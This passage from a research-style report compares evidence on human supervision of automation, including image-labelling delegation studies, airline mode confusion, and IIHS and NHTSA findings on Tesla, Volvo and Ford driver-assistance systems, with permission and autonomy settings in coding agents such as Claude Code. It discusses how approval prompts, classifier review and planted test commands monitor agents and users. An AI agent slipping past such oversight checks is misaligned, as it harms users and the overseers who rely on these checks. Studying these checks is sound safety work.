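People who learned the strategy delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in the group without advice. Fügener and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were willing to use the AI. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, and reached 77.5% when the software enforced the strategy. Neither 76.7% nor 77.5% was clearly different from the 77% the AI achieved alone.

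The remaining problem was that people misjudged which images they could handle. On images that at least 70% of people got right, certainty closely tracked how easy the image was. The fitted line rises from about 3.0 for images that 75% of people got right to 3.9 for images that everyone got right. On harder images, the line is almost flat, at 2.8 for images that only 20% got right and 2.9 for images that 60% did. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability *metaknowledge*, an accurate sense of what one knows.

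Participants could partly judge their own accuracy. In the group without advice, they were right about 87% of the images they felt most certain about and 43% of those they felt least certain about, excluding images they delegated. They could distinguish easy images from hard ones, but couldn't tell which hard ones they would get wrong. Similarly, a developer may recognize that `npm test` is harmless and that a long database command needs care, but not know whether they would spot the danger by reading the command.

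Feedback made little difference in a later experiment by the same researchers, in which 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each image. They delegated 12.4% of images and got 54.4% right, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% in a group without feedback. Accuracy in both groups was far lower than in the earlier experiments, so many participants may not have been trying hard enough to learn from feedback.

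Even so, this follow-up may be the most relevant result for autonomy settings, because people choosing a setting only have to compare their average performance with the machine's, not know which individual cases they will get wrong. By delegating everything, these participants would have gained more than 20 percentage points and over a dollar in pay, for less work. Yet half of them delegated no more than about 1% of the images. Overconfidence could explain this, and so could a reluctance to delegate that the earlier experiment didn't detect.

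The AI's success at delegating depended on how well it estimated its own accuracy. Its training images came from the same collection as the test images, and its average confidence, 76.9%, nearly matched its actual accuracy. The researchers therefore made the images blurrier, which reduced the AI's accuracy to 54%. In a simulation with the best confidence cutoff, delegating to people still raised accuracy to about 63%, compared with 48% for people alone.

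In Copilot's assisted permissions and Kiro's classifier-reviewed mode, a model similarly handles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to the user. This helps only if people can judge the cases that the model can't. In the image experiment, people would have been right about 56% of the images that the AI got wrong, judging from the upper limit in the table. But in Anthropic's test, people refused only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Passing more commands to the user would probably help much less than passing on images did, unless the prompts also explained what the commands would do.

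### What users would need to choose well

Alex Kirlik argued in 1993 that leaving an aid unused can be rational when engaging it takes effort. Leaving a better autonomy setting unused can be rational for the same reason. If the better setting saves *g* dollars per action and the user will need it for *n* actions, switching is worthwhile only when n × g exceeds the cost of switching to it and back.

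In the cost model, the benefit of switching modes depends heavily on the risk. In a sandbox, bypass mode costs about one cent less per action than classifier-reviewed mode. If each switch takes ten seconds, moving to bypass mode and back costs $0.33, so switching is worthwhile only for a run of at least 29 actions. When the agent has production access, a user who catches 90% of harmful actions saves $6.85 per action by moving from classifier review to manual approval, so switching is worthwhile even for one action. Switching infrequently is therefore reasonable for low-risk work but expensive if a user doesn't notice that an agent has gained access to something valuable.

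Coding agents already make it easy to switch levels, often with a single keystroke. It is harder to notice that the risk has changed and to remember to switch back. In the noise experiment with 60 participants, some could change the level at any time, some were prompted to consider changing it, and some had to make a choice. The group that had to choose did marginally better. A coding tool could ask the user to choose a level when an agent first tries to use production credentials, which would require far less vigilance than watching for that moment.

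Users would also need to learn about the harmful actions they miss. Operators of a simulated plant can see when its output goes wrong, and Fügener's participants could see the correct label, but a developer who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out. Planted test commands that never run could reveal these misses. Even so, the result of the feedback experiment suggests that telling people about each mistake may not be enough.

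A score that compares the user with the classifier on the same planted commands might work better, because people choosing a setting have to judge which of the two would catch more. Twenty planted commands are too few to measure one user's catch rate well, but the score would not have to be precise. A classifier that catches 83% would typically block 13 to 19 of the 20, far more than a user who catches 17% would refuse.

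## How drivers use partial automation on the road

Many cars can now steer and control their own speed on a highway while the driver watches the road. Drivers decide when to turn this on, much as developers choose an autonomy setting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has filmed drivers using these systems and surveyed owners. This evidence covers when people hand over control and how well they then supervise. But the field studies report results for groups of drivers, so they can't show whether the most attentive drivers use the automation most.

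IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) summarizes the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 1 system handles one part of driving. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower vehicle. Partial automation, or Level 2, adds lane centering, which steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver must still watch for hazards the car doesn't detect and take over immediately.

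The versions of Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist that IIHS studied require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise allow hands-free driving under certain conditions, but the driver must keep watching the road. All five systems resemble bypass mode more than manual approval, because the car acts without the driver's approval and the driver has to notice a mistake within seconds.

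### Knowing misuse and mode confusion

Drivers can fail as supervisors in two ways. In *knowing misuse*, a driver understands that the system needs watching but does something else, such as reading messages. In *mode confusion*, a driver is wrong about which features are on. They may be watching the road and still let the car drift because they expect it to steer itself.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode confusion in airliners in the early 1990s. The cockpit automation could fly the plane from takeoff to landing and gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It could also change modes without a direct command, for example on reaching a preset altitude. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip that included an aborted takeoff. Thirteen didn't realize that the automation was controlling thrust, so they didn't turn it off. Three others knew how it worked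 but didn't apply that knowledge at the time, and only four responded correctly.

Pilots can also change modes by accident. Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Selecting it then also activated a descent mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

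Similarly, answering a permission prompt in Claude Code or Cursor can change the agent's mode as a side effect. A developer who doesn't notice the change will keep expecting prompts that no longer appear.

In the simulator study, the six pilots who had only just trained on these aircraft tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. The 14 experienced pilots more often chose an intermediate level when the flight got busy. Experience seems to have improved pilots' choices, although the experienced pilots still made mode errors. Experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more overall, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether they switch back when a session becomes risky.

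### Attention during the first month

In a trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control alone or turn on Pilot Assist, while cameras recorded what they did. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they became to disengage, meaning to use electronics by hand or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, drivers were about as engaged as in manual driving, or more so.

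The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had first announced results for 20 drivers, half of them in a Range Rover, but it then found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video. It recoded that video and dropped the Range Rover data.

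The figure of 17 probably comes from a different comparison. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same ten drivers again along with 19 others. When the original ten used Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, their odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.55 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

Both ratios are based on very little driving. The analysis covered only highway driving above 25 miles per hour, and the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for about one hour of it in the last two weeks. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes, compared with about half a minute in the first two weeks. The 95% interval for the 17.4 figure runs from 3.4 to 88, so an increase is believable but its size is almost unknown.

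The other 19 drivers used the same two cars after software updates. The table shows how often drivers in each group were busy with something that occupies their eyes and hands, such as a phone, the car's controls, food or grooming.

| Group | Share of driving time with Pilot Assist on | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
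| First (10 drivers) | 7% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| Second (10 drivers) | 10% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| Third (9 drivers) | 35% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

The third group provides the strongest evidence because it used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, roughly twice as often as when they drove manually. They also differed from the other groups in that IIHS had recruited people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, its training had stressed the system's benefits, and the software was newer. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who spend a lot of time on highways, where the system works well, may relax sooner.

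Drivers who are more distracted when using partial automation are not necessarily in more danger. In the cost model, light supervision is sensible if the automation rarely fails, and a driver who glances at a phone is presumably safer in a car that keeps its lane than in one that doesn't. The third group was distracted for about nine more minutes per hour with Pilot Assist on. If the danger came only from distracted time, the system would have to roughly halve the danger of each distracted minute to keep the total danger the same. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it.

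Across the three groups, drivers also left the automation off for about 62% of the recorded hours. They used Pilot Assist for 23% and adaptive cruise control alone for the rest. They used automation less in the second half of the trial than in the first. The second group kept their hands on the wheel almost constantly while Pilot Assist was on. Before they got used to the system, the first two groups also seemed less distracted when using it than when driving manually, though with so few hours the overall difference could be due to chance. People can evidently supervise closely, at least while a system is new to them.

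Tesla drivers in a companion study used partial automation far more than the Volvo drivers did. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people, all new to partial automation, through a month with a 2020 Model 3. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about 870 each. The Volvo drivers averaged around 70 miles on Pilot Assist, although that figure leaves out driving on smaller roads or with unusable video.

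Autopilot showed a reminder when it did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel, which happened 3,858 times. The rate of first-stage reminders per mile rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks. In the seconds around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also responded faster, and fewer reminders escalated to louder warnings. They seem to have learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to clear the reminder, much as a developer can clear a permission prompt by clicking "approve" without reading the command.

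A reminder alone is poor evidence of inattention, because in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The study also covers only the periods around reminders and has no comparison with manual driving. The Volvo trial is therefore better evidence that people pay less attention with automation on. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says the safety effect of the Tesla drivers' shorter but more frequent lapses is hard to measure.

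Individual drivers differed greatly in the Tesla study too. Four of the 14 drivers ignored warnings for so long that Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver.

### What owners believe and what names suggest

Researchers can't tell from video what drivers think the car can handle. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road, which none of the three is designed for.

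With about 200 users of each system, the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two is much too large to be due to chance. The survey can't show what caused it. Driving hands-free every day may persuade people that a car needs no supervision, or people who already want to stop watching the road may buy the cars that come closest to allowing it. Users who said yes may have knowingly misused the system, or they may not have known that it required their attention.

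The percentages measure users' comfort rather than their behavior. Super Cruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking and warns anyone who looks away, so its users may rarely be able to act on that comfort. The survey also left out owners who had stopped using a system, and they probably trust it less. Some users found warnings and other safeguards annoying and tried to get around them, but most said the safeguards were helpful and made them feel safer.

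A product's name can shape what drivers believe about a system before they use it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, picked at random, and asked which activities would be safe while the system was on. They did not mention the car's brand or describe the system. According to IIHS, 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

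Respondents heard randomly chosen names, so the name itself must have caused most of this difference. But few respondents had used such a system, and experience may matter more than the name. The name "Super Cruise" did not stand out in Teoh's survey, yet regular users of the system were the most comfortable not watching the road. Other information can also mislead drivers. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) found that subtle differences in how materials describe a system strongly influence what people expect from it.

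The names of coding-agent settings could mislead people too. VS Code's "Autopilot" setting skips approvals, and its name might lead people to think the agent is more reliable than it is. "Auto" could cause mode confusion because it refers to different settings in Claude Code and Codex.

### Drivers who are wrong about what is on

Many drivers misread what their car is doing even when a display shows it. In another study that IIHS described in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Most of those without training struggled to recognize when lane centering was inactive. A brief introduction to the icons helped many people notice, but they often couldn't explain why lane centering had stopped. Mistakes may be more common on the road, since drivers have to do more than watch.

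Drivers also misunderstand what happens when they turn the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's and Nissan's lane centering stays on when the driver makes a small correction, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stops. In a survey of 1,260 owners of these four makes, most people in every group thought their system stayed on. Most of the General Motors and Tesla owners were therefore wrong, which is dangerous because they could make a small correction and expect the car to resume steering.

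Some owners don't know what equipment they have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that come with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane-keeping assistance. Mistaken owners often reported that they lacked information or had never tried the feature. Some non-use is therefore what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, because people who leave automation off have not always judged that they would do better without it.

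### What crash investigations add

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation in April 2024, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. It sorted the remaining 467 into three types, which correspond to different mistakes:

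- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to. Thirteen of these were fatal and killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road in conditions such as rain, where Tesla advises against using the system.
- In 111, the driver appears to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left its lane.

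The crashes on slippery roads come closest to a badly chosen autonomy setting. Even an attentive driver may be able to do little once the car has lost its grip, so the important decision was to turn Autopilot on. A developer who uses bypass mode with access to a live database makes the same kind of mistake.

The unintended cancellations look like mode confusion. Turning the wheel cancelled Tesla's automatic steering but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the cancellation. NHTSA also blames inattention, since a driver watching the lane would normally have noticed the drift.

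For the frontal crashes, NHTSA estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. This is strong evidence that these drivers weren't supervising well, because five seconds is normally plenty of time to start braking.

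Most Autopilot crashes could involve inattentive drivers even if most Autopilot users supervise well. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a hazard that their cars fail to detect, and 50 of them are looking away. If half of those 50 crash, along with 1% of the attentive drivers, there will be about 35 crashes. About 25 of them, or roughly 70%, will involve inattention, although 95% of the drivers were watching the road.

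NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate per mile because Tesla receives data mostly from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that US police record. NHTSA instead examined the circumstances of individual crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers confidence without doing enough to keep them engaged. Tesla had already recalled the cars to strengthen their warnings.

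The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, so it can trace causes in more detail. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes the death of a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. Near a left-hand highway exit, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit ramp. The car struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour.

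The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond. It concluded that the driver failed to respond because of overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a phone game. It also criticized Tesla for not monitoring the driver's engagement effectively. A cushion at the end of the barrier should have softened the impact, but an earlier crash had damaged it and nobody had repaired it. As with the coding-agent users who had no backups, the outcome was worse because a protection unrelated to supervision was missing.

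### Hands-free systems and Full Self-Driving

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both.

In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate at night. According to the NTSB, a witness changed lanes to avoid the Honda, then watched in the mirror as another vehicle hit it. So at least one attentive driver could avoid the Honda, although the witness may have had a better view than the driver who hit it.

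The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, is harder to interpret. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. It also faulted Ford for letting BlueCruise run at that speed. The driver was clearly unfit to supervise the car but was also unfit to drive it manually, so the crash doesn't show whether turning on BlueCruise made the trip more or less dangerous.

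Tesla's Full Self-Driving also makes turns and handles intersections, but the driver must still supervise it. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some users of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving described defeating the sensors that check for hands on the wheel, which is knowing misuse. In addition to the 467 crashes, NHTSA's review counted 75 with a test version of Full Self-Driving up to August 2023, one of them fatal. Without the miles driven or the number of times drivers stepped in, this count is weak evidence of how well people supervise the system.

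Early accounts of a crash can also point to the wrong failure. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, ran into a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the driver had overridden the car's driver assistance system. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026). The driver may have pressed the wrong pedal or misunderstood what the car was doing, but the accelerator data alone can't show which.

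## Attention monitoring, lockouts and recalls in cars

Most cars with partial automation check for signs that the driver is paying attention and warn drivers who show too few. Some models stop steering if the driver ignores the warnings. These measures address how well drivers supervise the system, while limits on where it will work address their decision to turn it on.

### What cars can detect

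The cheapest check is a torque sensor, which registers small turning forces on the steering wheel. It can fail to detect a hand that is holding the wheel still, and it cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. Drivers can also trigger it without using their hands. In the Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues, they cleared 3% of the reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Some carmakers instead use touch sensors, which detect a motionless hand but not where the driver is looking.

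A camera facing the driver can follow the head or eyes, so it can detect someone looking down at a phone. It misses a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

When the sensors detect too little attention, most systems start with a mild alert and make it stronger. The 2020 Model 3 in the Tesla study first showed a small icon and a flashing blue light, then added one tone, then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip (a *lockout*). A mild first alert avoids annoying or startling people, but a purely visual one doesn't help a driver who isn't looking at the display. In the study this silent first stage could last 15 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than a quarter of a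 mile.

Restricting a system to suitable roads doesn't require judging whether the driver is paying attention. It rules out some poor choices, such as using a highway system on streets with intersections, but a suitable road can still be dangerous. The fatal crashes in Mountain View and San Antonio were both on highways, and many Autopilot crashes happened on slippery roads. A restriction based on conditions works only if the car can detect those conditions. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded a separate investigation into how well Teslas detect poor visibility and warn the driver about it.

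### Drivers learn what satisfies the sensor

In the Tesla study, drivers let fewer reminders escalate as the month went on. The estimated rate of stronger alerts fell from 4.2 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot in the first week to 1.5 in the fourth. First-stage reminders also ended about 0.4 seconds sooner. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, so the improvement may have come from other ways of clearing the alert, such as turning a dial on the steering wheel.

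The reminders did much less to stop drivers from doing things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating. Drivers spent about 26% of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder on such activities, and about 23% of the ten seconds after it. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time around reminders spent on these activities rose by nine percentage points, as did the share spent looking away from both the road and the display. By the fourth week, drivers who took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

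The reminder itself could draw drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the display instead. A quick glance at a warning may be worthwhile if it regains a driver's attention, but about half of these drivers already had a hand on the wheel.

IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's summary of the study that if a system teaches people that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that. The drivers learned to produce the signal the car measured. Users of a coding tool that required them to scroll to the end of a command before approving it could easily learn to scroll without reading the command.

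Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and withdrawing automatic steering deters serious misuse. In earlier research, regular users found lockouts far more unpleasant than reminders. But one driver accounted for most of the lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects that driver's behavior. The lockouts also may not always have punished the right behavior. In eight of the nine cases with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began. Some drivers may not have understood the penalty, because three of the four locked-out drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds.

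### IIHS's ratings of safeguards

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems guard against misuse and inattention. It rated none of the 14 systems good, one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

To test the cars, IIHS engineers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars they also held a phone-sized foam block. The table combines the main requirements with the results from IIHS's ratings page, *Partial automation safeguards*.

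| Category | Main requirements for a good rating | Systems rated good, of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver monitoring | Checks both where the driver is looking and where the hands are | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third kind, or an emergency slowdown, within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slows down within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 |
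| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms every lane change | 12 |
| Resuming after a stop | Doesn't restart by itself after two minutes or if the driver isn't looking at the road | 7 |
| Shared steering | Stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | Won't work with seat belts unfastened, or with automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention off | 3 |

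Most systems did well at leaving decisions to the driver, such as when to change lanes, but badly at checking whether the driver was paying attention. Manual approval in a coding agent has a similar weakness, since it leaves every decision to the user without checking that they read the command.

The best reminders came quickly. When the test driver looked away with both hands on a foam block, Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven systems didn't give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. The BMW system didn't react to a covered camera, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

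The ratings assess the equipment, and IIHS did not show that drivers of better-rated cars crash less. Ford's two systems, including BlueCruise, had the best driver monitoring of the 14 rated. Both earned a good rating for reminders, although neither detected when the driver's hands were busy. But the two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated in 2024 involved BlueCruise. Two crashes can't show that its monitoring was ineffective, because nobody counted the crashes it may have prevented.

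IIHS does not seem to have rated any more systems since then. In January 2026 its ratings page still listed the 14 from 2024, including two Tesla systems with software that predated the Autopilot recall. The page's requirements now include a ban on using the automation above 80 miles per hour, which the 2024 announcement didn't mention. Carmakers have little incentive to improve, since IIHS's (2026) criteria for its Top Safety Pick awards cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention but not these safeguards. Regulators also put little pressure on carmakers when the ratings came out. In CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024), Harkey said there were no US federal regulations on the subject and no consistent guidance.

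### The Autopilot recall

A recall lets a regulator demand better safeguards in cars that people already own. NHTSA raised concerns about Autopilot with Tesla in October 2023. On December 12, Tesla recalled about two million cars (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In its filing, Tesla said the defect was that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), Tesla's software update had five parts:

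- An optional setting let drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel cancelled cruise control as well as automatic steering.
- Autopilot demanded more attention as the car approached traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned it on.
- Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
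- On two models, the attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

The first change addressed the crashes in which drivers had accidentally cancelled steering assistance. If cruise control switches off too, the car slows noticeably and alerts the driver. IIHS instead recommends that steering assistance stay on when the driver makes a small correction. Either design prevents the car from keeping its speed while nobody steers.

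But Tesla left this setting off in the cars it recalled. Owners had to find it in a menu, and drivers who didn't know they were at risk of this mistake had little reason to look. NHTSA's testers could also switch the setting on or off while driving. NHTSA had objected that drivers could use Autopilot off the highway, and the second change still let them do so, under stricter monitoring.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's remedy on April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites among its reasons that cars had crashed after the update and that part of the remedy was optional and reversible. Twenty updated cars had crashed. Nine hit something head-on, six lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. NHTSA's testers also found no difference in when the warnings began in updated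 cars with the camera covered. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy".

The 20 crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Checking this would require crash rates per mile before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy, and for the number of cars with the single-pull setting on. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published these figures or a conclusion.

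NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied with the update by the end of 2025. This figure includes every car that received the single-pull setting, even if its owner never turned it on.

Tesla stopped selling Autopilot on new cars in the United States in January 2026, more because of the name than because of the recall. A California judge had ruled the month before that calling the system "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Auto Connected Car News' *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that the change also covered Canada, that Autopilot remained standard on new cars in Europe and that existing owners kept the software. Whether the recall worked therefore still matters to about two million owners.

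*Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri interstate in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged, but redacted its account of the crash and the entry on whether the system was being used where it was designed to work. Without those details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether better monitoring would have helped.

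### The case for skipping partial automation

Google went further and gave up on driver assistance because of drivers' inattention. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees who had promised to keep watching the road. Cameras in the cars showed that some didn't. Google later described one who searched the back seat for a laptop while the car was going about 65 miles per hour. The company worked instead on cars that need no human supervision, a project that became Waymo.

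Google's account gives striking examples but no rates, so the trial is weaker evidence of inattention than the Volvo study. But unlike the Volvo study, it shows inattention among people who had explicitly agreed to watch and knew they were using a prototype. The argument for skipping partial automation is that each improvement gives people less reason to watch, so a system that is good but still needs supervision may be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic took a smaller step in the same direction when it had a classifier handle most approvals in Claude Code instead of trying to keep users alert.

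Waymo's later record supports Google's decision. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do. But removing the driver removes a possible check on the software. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining a software fix in 2,895 Waymo vehicles after violations involving school buses. The crash comparison covers only driverless cars and ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show how either would compare with partial automation under strict monitoring.

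Defenders of monitored partial automation can point to the decline in escalated alerts, which suggests that drivers respond to safeguards. They can also argue that lane centering may protect people who would have been distracted anyway.

On its ratings page, IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and says there is no evidence that it makes driving safer. By contrast, Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent some kinds of crashes. Those features act only when something goes wrong, so drivers have less opportunity to hand the driving over to them.

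A lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't prove harm, and a fair comparison is difficult. Highways have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any kind of road, and people mostly use partial automation there. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and drive equally far on both. Their average is two crashes per million miles. A system used only on highways would have a rate of one, so it would appear to halve the risk even if it had no effect. Cars with partial automation also tend to have automatic emergency braking, whose benefit could be mistaken for a benefit of partial automation or hide a harm from it.

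### How far the comparison with coding agents holds

Cars are a useful comparison because both drivers and developers watch a machine that usually gets things right. But the consequences of looking away differ, and some of the differences favor developers.

Drivers typically have seconds to respond to a failure. A developer has unlimited time to answer a permission prompt and may have none in bypass mode, so evidence on how quickly drivers take over is of little use in either case. Evidence on whether drivers are watching the road is more relevant, especially to developers who plan to interrupt the agent when something goes wrong.

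A developer can also review a code edit afterwards and undo it, unlike a car crash. The record of partial driving automation therefore overstates the risk of lightly supervising ordinary code edits. It is a better guide to the risk of irreversible actions, such as leaking a password.

Drivers risk their own lives, yet one group of Volvo drivers was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist on. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands only because the code wasn't theirs. It doesn't refute the objection, because the danger in any one minute of highway driving is small and drivers may not feel it. In both driving and coding, the choice can also harm people who had no say in it, such as other road users or an employer's customers.

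In the cost model, a sandbox reduces *L*, the loss when something goes wrong, whatever the agent does and however little the user watches. Cars have no real equivalent. Keeping a car on highways mainly reduces *p*, the chance of a harmful action, because highways are easier for the software. It doesn't reduce *L*, which may well be larger at highway speed. Carmakers depend on an attentive driver partly because they can't confine a moving car the way a sandbox confines an agent, so a lockout that makes sense in a car could be pointless for an agent working on a disposable copy of a project.

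Cars can observe more of a person's behavior than coding tools can, since a camera can detect that a driver has looked away. A coding tool can record how long a user took to answer a prompt and whether they opened the list of changes, but a slow answer may only mean that the user had stepped away. After repeated refusals, Claude Code brings back prompts and Codex ends the turn, but these rules respond to the agent's behavior and don't check whether the user is paying attention.

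A coding tool could, however, measure supervision more directly than a car can. A planted command like the ones in Anthropic's test shows whether the user recognizes danger. Steering sensors and cameras measure only signs that a driver might recognize it, and a carmaker can't safely stage a false hazard for a customer driving at 70 miles per hour.

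## Choosing a default setting

A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. In 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from manual approval to a classifier, while Codex, Kiro and Copilot still ask the user by default. Whether Anthropic's change was a good decision depends on how well people and classifiers catch harmful actions, why people keep defaults, and which settings they switch to when they don't.

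### Why people keep defaults

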